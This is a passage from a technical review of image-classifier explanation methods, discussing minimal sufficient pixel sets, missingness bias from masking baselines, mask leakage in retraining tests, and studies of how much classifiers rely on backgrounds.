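4. If the label does not survive, record the region as one set. Remove it from the full picture and start again with the rest.
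5. Stop when the rest of the picture no longer gets the label.

The segments shrink with the region, so the search starts with coarse cuts and ends with fine ones. For a ResNet-101, it takes about 8.5 seconds per picture with 16 segments, or half a second with four.

Kawano and colleagues state that removing any one segment from a finished set changes the label, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the label's score is 0.40. Hiding segment X lowers it to 0.38 and gives another class the highest score, while hiding segment Y raises it to 0.50. The search picks X because it changes the score less, then stops because the label has changed, even though it could have removed Y. Some sets may therefore be larger than necessary, which would leave less of the picture for other sets and lower the number found.

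For one photograph that ResNet-101 labels "Egyptian cat", the search found six sets, each enough by itself to produce the label. They included the right eye with the stripes on the face, each ear, and the stripes on the body, so this network could give the label without either eye. Kasmi and colleagues had concluded from a single minimal image that a classifier needs the fine detail around a cat's eyes. Their network, picture and components may all have been different, but the six sets show how easily one minimal image can make a replaceable part look essential. In a photograph labelled "leaf beetle", some sets contained only background, which supports Carter and colleagues' point that background can be enough.

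The number of sets tracks accuracy closely. Kawano and colleagues ran ResNet-101 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and grouped them by number of sets:

| Sets found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% |

Most of the rise comes between one set and two. The same pattern appeared with white, black and random baselines, though accuracy for pictures with one set was higher with these baselines, at about 60%.

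The count can also be used to compare networks. Across networks, the average number of sets in 1,000 pictures had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on the full validation set, higher than for average confidence or two related measures of certainty. Counting sets requires no true labels, so Kawano and colleagues propose it for choosing between models when only unlabelled pictures are available. But their networks range from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee that the count can rank two similar modern networks correctly.

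The number of sets found in a picture depends on how the search divides it. The cat picture had three, six, seven or eight, depending on the division. Kawano and colleagues advise caution with the sets for any single image and trust averages more. They don't report whether the count predicts errors on individual pictures better than confidence does. When a network's confidence is low, hiding almost any part of the picture changes the label, so a low count may mostly reflect low confidence.

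### Are sets smaller or larger when the network is wrong?

Carter and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 pictures the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient sets than those they classified correctly. This held for all three networks at every confidence threshold, and on corrupted pictures. They took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes real mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found instead that all 15 of their networks had larger sets when they were wrong. They estimated the increase at 2.6% of the picture, with a standard error of 0.4%, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between networks. On 50 pictures from another dataset, Caltech-256, the increase was 3.3%.

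The two studies differ in almost everything except the baseline:

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | 3 small convolutional networks | 15 large networks, 6 of them transformers |
| Stopping rule | Fixed confidence | Original label, at any confidence |
| Pictures included | Only those that reach the threshold | All |
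| Search | Backward selection, pixel by pixel | ReX ranking, then adding pixels |
| Baseline | Zero after normalisation | Zero after preprocessing |

A pixel set to zero after normalisation has the mean colour. If Kelly and colleagues also centred their pixel values, as is usual for these networks, their baseline was close to the mean colour too. The baseline is therefore unlikely to have caused the conflict.

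The stopping rule and the choice of pictures are more likely explanations. A network's top score tends to be lower when its label is wrong. If the full picture scores 0.35 for the winning class and 0.33 for the runner-up, losing a little evidence can change the label, so the search has to keep much of the picture. Kelly and colleagues included such pictures, which are common in ImageNet because its classes are often similar. One of their examples has the true label "home theater", but two networks labelled it "television". Carter and colleagues left out every picture that scored below the threshold, which removed the most uncertain errors.

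Kawano and colleagues' results fit this account. They used the label rule on ImageNet, and the classifier was wrong on almost half of the pictures with only one set. Because separate sets cannot overlap, a picture with ten sets must have mostly small ones, while a picture with one set can have a large one. Their data do not give set sizes, but if errors go with large sets under the label rule, we would expect frequent errors on pictures with few sets.

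Carter and colleagues rule out uncertainty as the cause of their own result, though. Even among the pictures that passed the threshold, the networks were less confident when they were wrong. That should have made the sets for misclassified pictures larger, but they were smaller.

The mix of classes might be the cause instead. Set size varied significantly with the predicted class in their experiments, and their comparison pooled the classes. In this invented example, errors have larger sets within each class but smaller sets overall:

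| Predicted class | Correct pictures | Average set | Wrong pictures | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 | 4% | 10 | 5% |
| Frog | 100 | 1% | 90 | 2% |
| Both | 200 | 2.5% | 100 | 2.3% |

The reversal happens because most of the errors are predictions of "frog", a class that needs few pixels. To exclude this effect, Carter and colleagues would have to compare errors with correct predictions within each predicted class. The same check would be useful for Kelly and colleagues' result, because their statistical model allowed for differences between networks, but they don't mention allowing for differences between classes.

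The search methods may add to the difference. Backward selection on a small picture can pick out a few scattered pixels that happen to raise the score, and such pixels could well exist when the model makes a confident mistake. In ReX, when a label is easily lost, few combinations of blocks keep it, which probably makes the ranking cruder and the final set larger than necessary. ReX sets also vary in size between studies. The three networks in Kelly and Chockler's experiments needed about 4% of the picture on average, less than any of the 15 here.

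An experiment could separate most of these explanations by applying both stopping rules with both searches to one network and one dataset, then comparing wrong and correct predictions that have the same predicted class and similar confidence. Until someone does this, set size is a poor warning sign for errors. For EVA Giant, the average set covers 5.2% of the picture when the label is right and 6.5% when it is wrong. A user who applied Carter and colleagues' finding would distrust predictions with smaller sets, which for this network tend to be the correct ones. Kelly and colleagues propose set size as an extra check on a network's output but concede that so small a difference may have limited practical value.

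## How hiding the background changes the classifier's input

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a background means replacing it with other values. When Kasmi and colleagues hide the background of their fox image, the network still processes that area, which now has a flat colour and a border that traces the animal.

Hiding the background can distort a minimal image in two ways. The replacement may help restore the label, for instance because the outline alone resembles a fox, and the minimal image then contains too little. The label may also fail to return because the picture is an out-of-distribution input, one so unlike the training pictures that the output is a poor guide to how the network handles normal ones. In that case, the search has to add components that the network would not need in a normal picture, so the minimal image contains too much.

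### What zero looks like

The colour of a zero depends on when the program sets it. In raw pixel values, zero is black. Most ImageNet networks, however, receive normalised values. For each colour channel, the program subtracts the average over the training pictures and divides by the standard deviation. With the usual figures for red, on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value v becomes

(v − 0.485) / 0.229

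A zero after normalization corresponds to the channel's average before it, which is 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, so the hidden area becomes a slightly warm grey. Black becomes about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the three channels, the lowest values the network can receive from a real picture.

The same choice arises with wavelet coefficients. Removing only a region's detail coefficients blurs it. If the mask also removes the approximation coefficients, the region turns black if the program transforms raw pixel values, or mean grey if it transforms normalised ones.

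Kasmi and colleagues mask the approximation along with the details, so WCAM can hide a background completely. They do not say whether they apply the transform before or after normalisation, so the network's input could be either black or grey around the cat and the fox.

The order also affects WCAM's ranking, because its random masks mostly weaken cells instead of removing them. Halving all of a region's coefficients makes the region half as bright if they were computed from raw values, but moves it halfway towards grey if they were computed from normalised values. A network could easily respond differently to these two changes.

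### What blank patches do to the prediction

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied missingness bias, their term for errors caused by the replacement itself rather than by the loss of what it replaced. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches, either in random order or in an order based on salience, a measure of how sensitive a ResNet-50's output was to each patch. They turned the removed patches black for the ResNet-50 but left them out of the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which transformers allow.

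With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This suggests that black patches do more than remove information, since otherwise the errors should spread over many classes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues first removed the least salient patches, which tend to lie in the background. The transformer mostly kept its label or gave a related one. An Inception network, a VGG network and an adversarially trained ResNet had the same problem as the ordinary ResNet.

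Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, hid a growing share of each picture from a ResNet-50 and averaged its accuracy over all shares, from nothing hidden to everything hidden. The last column shows their own method, layer masking, which runs the network's layers only on the visible part.

| Patches hidden first | Black | Mean colour | Layer masking |
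|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Hiding random parts of the picture with black or grey patches hurt accuracy more than hiding the most important parts. Loss of information can't explain this, because hiding the most important parts should hurt more, as it does with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, while patches over the most important parts lie close together and form a single blob.

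A plain background around a fox is also one connected area, so it should cause less trouble than scattered patches. But on the way to a minimal image, WCAM tests partial pictures with only some approximation cells restored. These are grids of filled and blank squares, each 32 pixels wide with the Haar wavelet. Jain and colleagues also tested black patches of this size and still found the bias, though very large patches reduced it.

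The search may have had to restore the fine detail around the cat's eyes to outweigh the effect of the blank squares, which is another reason to doubt that the classifier needs that detail. The finding that the background can be removed is less affected by this problem. Blank areas mostly push a prediction towards unrelated classes, so if the label stays the same, the remaining image probably contains strong evidence for it, unless the colour or outline of the blank area favours that label.

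### A border in the shape of the object

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a mask's outline favours a label. They took pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and covered the labelled object with a mask of its exact shape. If the network still gave the right label, the evidence could have come from the background or from the shape of the mask.

To tell these apart, they cut each mask into four quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same colour and area as the original but no longer resembles the object. It also tends to uncover part of the object, so accuracy should rise. A small rise suggests that the classifier could already identify the object from the shape of the intact hole.

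Averaged over all classes, the rise was largest with layer masking, so black and grey holes revealed more about the object's class. The difference was especially clear for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and whose usual colours, black and grey, are close to the colour of the mask. For some classes, such as T-shirts, the network could do better with the intact hole than with the broken one.

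The mask's colour can also lead the network to the wrong label. With black masks, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse, and it mistook the bee eater, a colourful bird, for a kite or a vulture. The same kind of mask can therefore make the visible part of a picture seem more important than it is for one class and less important than it is for another.

These masks cover the object, whereas a minimal image usually hides the background, but in both cases the border follows the object's outline. A fox on plain black has a sharper outline than a fox in long grass. Any mask that follows the edge of the object produces this outline, whereas the artificial barn was drawn by an optimiser. The label may therefore survive without the background partly because the mask has made the shape clearer.

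### Whether newer networks behave alike

Jain and colleagues trained their networks on pictures altered only by random cropping and flipping. Many later training recipes also cover parts of the pictures with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained this way and found that grey patches lowered its accuracy far less, but it still seemed to use the shape of the mask for sunglasses and megaliths. Blank areas are probably also closer to what EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 were trained on, because both models were trained to predict hidden patches.

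Black patches affect transformers less than they affect ResNets, even when the patches stay in the input. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a bias in ViT-B/16, a larger transformer that they trained on medical images. The network correctly predicted "tumor" for one brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

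Their measure compares how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If q_c is the share of full pictures that get label c, and p_c is the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

Suppose a network labels 50% of the full scans and 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If masking doesn't change the share of scans given each label, the bias is zero, even if individual scans have swapped labels.

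A shift towards "healthy" can be reasonable, because the mask may cover the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the central patches visible, where a tumour is most likely to be, and the shift remained. This supports their interpretation, although the mask could still hide a tumour near the edge.

Medical images vary much less than ImageNet photographs, and Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how data variety and architecture together affect the bias. We therefore can't assume from the 2022 results that a current ImageNet classifier has the same bias, or that it has none.

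### Several colours, blur and noise

The simplest precaution is to repeat a test with several baselines. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours, including black, white, red and green, and compared the most important patches for every pair of colours. The agreement was barely better than for patches chosen at random. Trędowicz and colleagues found that the baseline matters for transformers too, by replacing blur with grey around the pixels that SEAMS had selected.

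If the label stays the same whether the hidden background is filled with black, white or grey, it does not depend on one particular colour. It could still depend on the border between the visible and hidden parts, which is in the same place each time. Networks can also fail in the same way with different fills. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they used the mean colour, one random colour per picture, and a random colour for every pixel.

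Blur leaves no hard border and keeps the colours natural. It reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet but did not remove it. But blur may not hide enough, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what many pictures showed after blurring them entirely.

Blurring has a serious weakness as a test of whether a classifier uses the background, because the network can still recognise what has been blurred. Suppose a network recognises snow equally well whether it is sharp or blurred. Blurring the snow behind a fox then won't change the prediction, so the background will seem irrelevant even if the network depends on it. Balasubramanian and Feizi make the same point about any change that only degrades part of a picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless describes blurring as a good candidate for erasing information, though it notes that researchers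 have not agreed on a best method.

Random noise, which Kolek and colleagues use in CartoonX, hides the content more thoroughly, and averaging over many draws keeps the result from depending on any one fill. But random coarse coefficients produce soft blotches and random fine ones produce grain, and a network may associate either with some class of object.

### Generated content

A generative model can fill the hidden area with something plausible, so that the classifier receives a picture that looks normal. Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues proposed this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), with a method called FIDO-CA. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes its goal as finding the mask z that minimises

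−log f_c(G(z, x)) + λ · Σ z_i

where G(z, x) is the picture after the generator has filled every pixel that z does not keep. The first term is small when the class score is high, and the second adds a cost for each kept pixel. FIDO-CA is therefore a search for a small sufficient set, with generated content as the baseline.

FIDO-CA carries out this search by giving every pixel a probability of removal. It draws a mask from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities.

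In one of Chang and colleagues' example photographs, the method highlights pixels in the net around a tench, a kind of fish. A competing method misses the net. Chang and colleagues suggest that the net is context that affects the classifier's prediction. If so, generated content can reveal a use of the background that other baselines hide, though this is only one picture.

The main objection is that the generator may put back what the mask removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is hidden. If a snout is the most likely thing to be there, the generator will paint one. Kolek and colleagues raise the same concern in their work on shearlets. If a minimal image kept only a fox's ears, the generator might paint the face below them. The classifier would then return the original label, and the ears would look sufficient even though the classifier had received a whole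 face.

Similarly, a generator that fills in the background around a fox may well paint snow or forest, because the foxes in its training pictures had those backgrounds. The classifier would still label the picture a fox, but it would have received a typical fox background, so the test would not show whether the label depends on one.

The quality of the fill also matters. Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), added a generator to LIME and found that the heatmaps were more stable than ordinary ones mainly for the kinds of picture the generator could fill well. A typical ReX set leaves about 96% of the picture to fill, which is probably much harder than repairing a single hole. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises existing generators for over-regularising the result and replaces them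 with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the statistical properties of the originals.

### Leaving the hidden area out

A vision transformer does not need a black or grey fill. Each of its patch tokens also records the patch's position, and its layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete the tokens for the hidden patches before they reach those layers.

Jain and colleagues found that this nearly removed the bias. A ViT-S they trained with half the patches missing behaved much like the ordinary one, so the ordinary network could already handle missing patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows pictures that transformers still classify correctly after token removal, while a ResNet-50 mislabels the masked versions. These examples don't show how often this happens.

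Token removal suits some minimal images better than others because it works on whole patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. A patch on the fox's outline must be kept or removed along with its strip of background. If the minimal image is made of scattered pixels, they may touch most of the patches, which leaves few to remove. Token removal also doesn't work for most wavelet masks. If a mask removes a patch's fine detail but keeps its coarse shape, the token has to stay, with altered content.

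Balasubramanian and Feizi say that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the baseline colour and the shape of the mask. This is true of the colour, but information about the shape may remain. The remaining tokens encode their original positions, which together form a coarse silhouette on a grid of 14 by 14 patches. A network could use this silhouette, but we would need a test to know whether any network does.

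On their medical images, Sridhar and colleagues tried a related technique in which the transformer keeps all its tokens but ignores the hidden ones. They report that a simple correction to the network's output often reduced the bias more than this technique did. Removing the hidden area from the calculation may therefore be a less complete solution than the ImageNet results suggest.

For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking does something similar. At every layer it takes these steps:

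1. Fill the hidden cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
2. Run the layer on the result.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if any of the cells that went into it was visible, and set the others to zero.

The filled strip prevents a sudden jump at the border that would set off the network's edge detectors. With half of a picture's patches hidden at random, a ResNet-50 with layer masking kept an accuracy of over 70%. But the method needs access to the inside of the network and changes how every layer works, so strictly speaking, a minimal image made this way explains the altered network rather than the original.

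### Retraining on masked pictures

Another approach is to include blank areas in the training pictures, so that they are no longer unusual input. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 to test importance rankings, and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher blanks out the top-ranked pixels in every picture and trains a new network on the altered pictures. If the ranking found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half the patches black, it kept its labels much better under masking.

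Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the new network isn't the one under study. It may have learned to use whatever remains visible, so pixels that are sufficient for the new network may not be sufficient for the original.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a further problem. If the mask depends on the class, a new network can learn to read the class from the mask. They describe this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after masking and filling. Then

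I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that the filled picture gives about the class, and it limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is what the picture adds once the mask is known, which is what a researcher wants to measure. The second is the information that the mask gives on its own, and the third subtracts the part of it that a network can't recover from the filled picture. If the fill is one fixed colour, a network can find the mask by looking for that colour. The third term is then close to zero, so the left side includes nearly all the information that the mask gives about the class.

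In an example from Rong and colleagues, a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and each mask covers the object. The visible background contains no information about the answer, but the mask's position reveals it, so a retrained network can classify every picture correctly without receiving any of the object's pixels.

To measure the effect on CIFAR-10, they used eight importance methods to make masks of the top-ranked pixels, then trained ResNet-18 networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The best result was almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. A second small network could tell filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors when the fill was the mean colour.

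To fix this, they fill in the hidden pixels in a way that is harder to detect. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are also hidden, the program solves the equations for all the hidden pixels together.

Rong and colleagues tested this fill by ranking the eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with the mean colour and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made rankings with and without retraining similar, so Rong and colleagues left out the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD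 because ordinary insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the mask. The insertion and deletion scores for WCAM and WAM, which used a baseline of zero, may have the same flaw.

This fill works less well when the kept pixels are scattered, because averaging between them can rebuild much of the scene, as in the control experiment with SEAMS.

Instead of retraining the network, Sridhar and colleagues correct its class scores with a method called MCal. Before the network converts its list of scores, z, to probabilities, MCal replaces z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected output for a masked picture matches the network's label for the full one. W and b contain six numbers in total for two classes and 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction of that size may overfit.

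MCal is also a questionable aid to finding minimal images, because it is trained to recover the original label from masked pictures, and the search is supposed to test whether that label returns. If masking tends to turn "tumor" into "healthy", the correction will raise the score for "tumor" in general, even for masks that hide the tumor.

### Whether the 5% subsets gave away the label

Carter and colleagues retrained networks on 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture and found that they did much better with selected pixels than with random ones, by almost 44 points for ResNet18. Mask leakage may help explain this gap. Random masks contain no information about the class, whereas backward selection chooses pixels because they support the predicted class. The gap could therefore come from the selected pixels' colours, their positions, or both.

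All the conditions for leakage are present. Carter and colleagues filled the rest of each picture with the mean colour, which is easy to detect. The choice of pixels can also encode the class, since choosing 51 of 1,024 pixels can carry nearly 290 bits and identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3.

Rong and colleagues' result does not prove that this happened, because their masks came from gradient-based rankings, and backward selection may produce masks that contain less information about the class. A researcher could easily check this by training a network on Carter and colleagues' masks alone, with white for kept pixels and black for the rest. If the network reached 90% accuracy or more, the retraining result would not be evidence that the colours matter. If it stayed near 10%, leakage could not explain the gap. If accuracy fell in between, the researcher could fill each mask's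 kept pixels with colours from a picture of another class, and see whether a retrained network predicts the class of the mask or the class of the colours.

The leak would not affect the original networks' accuracy on the subsets in the same way, because those networks never trained on masks. The pattern of kept pixels could still affect their predictions, but they could not have learned how that pattern relates to the class.

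### Checking a single minimal image

A researcher with one minimal image and access to the classifier can test for most of these effects without retraining anything:

1. Keep the mask fixed and rebuild the picture with black, the mean colour, white, blur and noise in the hidden area. Record the label and its score each time.
2. Run each baseline by itself, with no components restored.
3. Keep the shape of the mask but remove the content, for example by painting the kept area a flat colour. Try several pairs of colours, because a dark shape may suit one class and a light shape another.
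4. Apply the same mask to pictures of other classes and see whether the score for the original label rises.

Step 3 doesn't work for a wavelet mask that keeps different scales in different places, because such a mask has no single outline to paint. The researcher can still do step 4 by keeping the same cells and taking their coefficients from another picture.

These are invented results for a fox whose full photograph gets a score of 0.80:

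| Input | Score for "fox" | Top label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal image on black | 0.62 | Fox |
| Minimal image on the mean colour | 0.57 | Fox |
| Minimal image on blur | 0.78 | Fox |
| Minimal image on noise | 0.09 | Jigsaw puzzle |
| Blur alone | 0.45 | Fox |
| Grey fox shape on black | 0.04 | Wolf |

The first two rows support the claim that the visible part of the fox is enough. The blur row adds no support, because the blurred photograph gets the label even with no sharp pixels. The grey shape scores well above the average of 0.001 for a thousand classes, so the network responds to the outline, but the outline alone scores far below 0.62. The outline could still contribute more when combined with fur and eyes. Fading the border over a few pixels would show whether the score depends on a sharp edge.

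The noise row needs a follow-up test. Either the evidence in the minimal image is weak, or the noise itself leads this network to predict "jigsaw puzzle". Putting the same noise around several other animals would help decide. If the network also labels those images "jigsaw puzzle", we can infer little about the fox from the failure.

These checks take a few dozen runs of the classifier, far fewer than WCAM needs to rank its cells. Kasmi and colleagues don't report them for the cat and the fox, so their result is known to hold only for the baseline they used.

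## Why a dispensable background may still influence the model

Suppose a network still labels a photograph "fox" after a researcher hides the snow around the animal. The network can produce the label without the snow, but the snow may still influence it. The snow alone might be enough to produce the label "fox", or it might raise the fox score without determining the label.

### Four possible cases

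Divide a picture into an object and a background, and run the classifier on each with the other part at the baseline. Hiding one part means keeping only the other, so these two runs also show whether each part is necessary. If the full picture gets the label, there are four possible results:

| Object alone gets the label | Background alone gets the label | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either part is enough, and neither is necessary |
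| Yes | No | The label depends on the object, though the background may change the score |
| No | Yes | The label depends on the background, though the object may change the score |
| No | No | The label needs something from both |

The test Kasmi and colleagues ran on their cat and fox rules out the last two rows but cannot distinguish the first from the second.

In the first row, even an unchanged score does not show that the network ignores the background. Suppose the score for "fox" is the larger of two numbers, 0.9 from the animal and 0.9 from the snow. Hiding the snow leaves the score at 0.9, and so does hiding the animal. The snow affects the score only when the evidence from the animal is weak or missing, as in a photograph of a dog in snow.

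In the second row, the score can change while the label stays the same. In the invented peacock picture, for example, the grass raised the score but did not decide the label. For an animal in poor light, the label might depend on a higher score from the background. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) therefore tracks the probability of the true class as well as the top label for 4,050 objects, each shown on several backgrounds.

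### Swapping one background for another

A blank background is meant to give the classifier no evidence for any other class. A real but unusual background may give such evidence, and a network that classifies an object correctly on a blank background may fail on an unusual one. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built the best-known test of this in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They made seven altered versions of each picture. Five used an outline of the object traced by a program called GrabCut, and the other two used the rectangular box that annotators had drawn around it.

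The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on a larger set of unaltered pictures from the same nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
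| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's shape | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of the background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% |

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 11%, so backgrounds contain information about the class. A network trained on whole pictures need not use that information. The 43.6% in the table is better evidence that some do, because it comes from a network trained on whole pictures and tested with the object removed. Networks trained on all of ImageNet did much worse on the same pictures, at 12% to 21%.

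Some of the information in background-only pictures comes from the box covering the object rather than the background. A network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, probably because the size of the box indicates the size of the object.

The main measure in the study is the BG-gap, the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The gap is 14.3 points for the ResNet-50 in the table. It ranged from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and from 6 to 14 for networks trained on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the gap was generally smaller for the ImageNet networks. Finer classes and more training pictures each reduced it only slightly.

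### Why the same-class background is a useful control

Cutting an object out and pasting it elsewhere leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background. Accuracy drops by 20.7 points from the original pictures to Mixed-Rand, but 6.4 of those points are already lost in Mixed-Same, where the new background still suits the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the backgrounds by comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same. Both versions went through the same cutting and pasting, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of that editing.

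Blanking has no such matching comparison. Accuracy falls by 12.2 points when the background turns black, but the drop may come from losing a helpful background, from the distortions that black areas and sharp outlines cause, or both.

The control is still imperfect. A fringe of green around a cut-out insect blends into another leafy background but stands out against the sea, so such traces may do more harm in Mixed-Rand. The BG-gap also combines two effects, because a random background removes support for the right class and, about eight times in nine, adds support for a wrong one. The ResNet-50 did better on black backgrounds than on random ones, which suggests that support for wrong classes accounts for a large part of the gap.

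The same problem affects the claim by Xiao and colleagues that a network "requires" the background for about 35% of pictures. They counted each picture that the network classified correctly with its original background but incorrectly with the object on a random one. The new background, rather than the loss of the old one, may have caused some of those errors. This network, which was trained on fewer pictures than the one in the table, got 53.6% right on random backgrounds but 63.2% on black.

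They also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tried made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background did this to up to 52% of non-insect objects.

### Background-only accuracy under the best zoom

A similar search lies behind a striking figure from Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*. They covered the main objects in ImageNet pictures and gave what was left to networks trained on whole pictures. With the usual single crop, the transformer ViT-B/32 labelled 13.38% of the covered pictures correctly. With the best zoom for each picture, it reached 45.23%. (Both figures use ReaL, a revised set of ImageNet labels.)

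To find the best zoom, Taesiri and colleagues began with 324 versions of each picture, at 36 scales and nine positions. They counted a picture as correct if the network labeled any version correctly, so a program that named a different one of the 1,000 classes on each try would be right for 32.4% of pictures without looking at them. The background test used a reduced list, which seems to have had 168 versions for this network, so guessing this way would still be right for about 17% of pictures.

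Picking the best zoom requires knowing the true label, and most of the accuracy gain disappears without it. On full pictures with the ordinary ImageNet labels, ViT-B/32 got 75.75% with one crop and 97.19% with the best zoom. When Taesiri and colleagues instead used the zoomed-in version on which the network was most confident, accuracy was 74.35%. Averaging over the zoomed-in versions gave 79.31%.

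The single-crop figure of 13.38% is therefore a better estimate of how often the background alone leads this network to the right label. It also limits how many pictures can belong in the first row of the four-case table. The network labelled 71.78% of pictures correctly from the object alone. Even if every picture with a sufficient background also had a sufficient object, fewer than one in five of those object-only successes would have a background that was enough as well. (The boxes are rectangular, so "object alone" includes some of the surroundings.)

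Using the best zoom can also make the background seem less important. With the best zoom, accuracy was 98.75% on full pictures and 95.50% on objects alone, so Taesiri and colleagues conclude that only 3.25% of pictures required the background. With one crop, the difference was 10.1 percentage points.

### Background reliance in newer networks

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between "same class" and "random class" with a sliding scale. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class. If u_i and u_j are the lists for classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

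D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

which is small when the two lists point in similar directions. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting the values on a common scale. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds, choosing object classes at every distance from the class that each background originally belonged to.

They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and versions of CLIP. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. They pasted the objects the same way in every composite, and the decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position and the visibility of the pasted edge. Some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, instead gave higher accuracy for distant objects. Distances from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, produced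 a different curve, so the result depends on a measure of similarity learned from pictures.

The same study ran both halves of the four-case test. Putting objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Given only the backgrounds, six models predicted the right label for 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong labels were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. A background can therefore narrow down the possible labels without determining the exact one, and a test that checks only the exact label would miss this.

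A weakness of the background-only result is that Bersch and colleagues filled the object's place with generated content, though under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided generators because one might, for instance, fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, shows how much the effect varies between objects. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared the accuracy with that for the same objects on plain grey. These are some of the average changes, in percentage points, for 20 ImageNet classifiers choosing among the eight object labels:

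| Object | Clouds | Sea | Building | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 | −44.1 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 | −18.9 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 | +0.3 |

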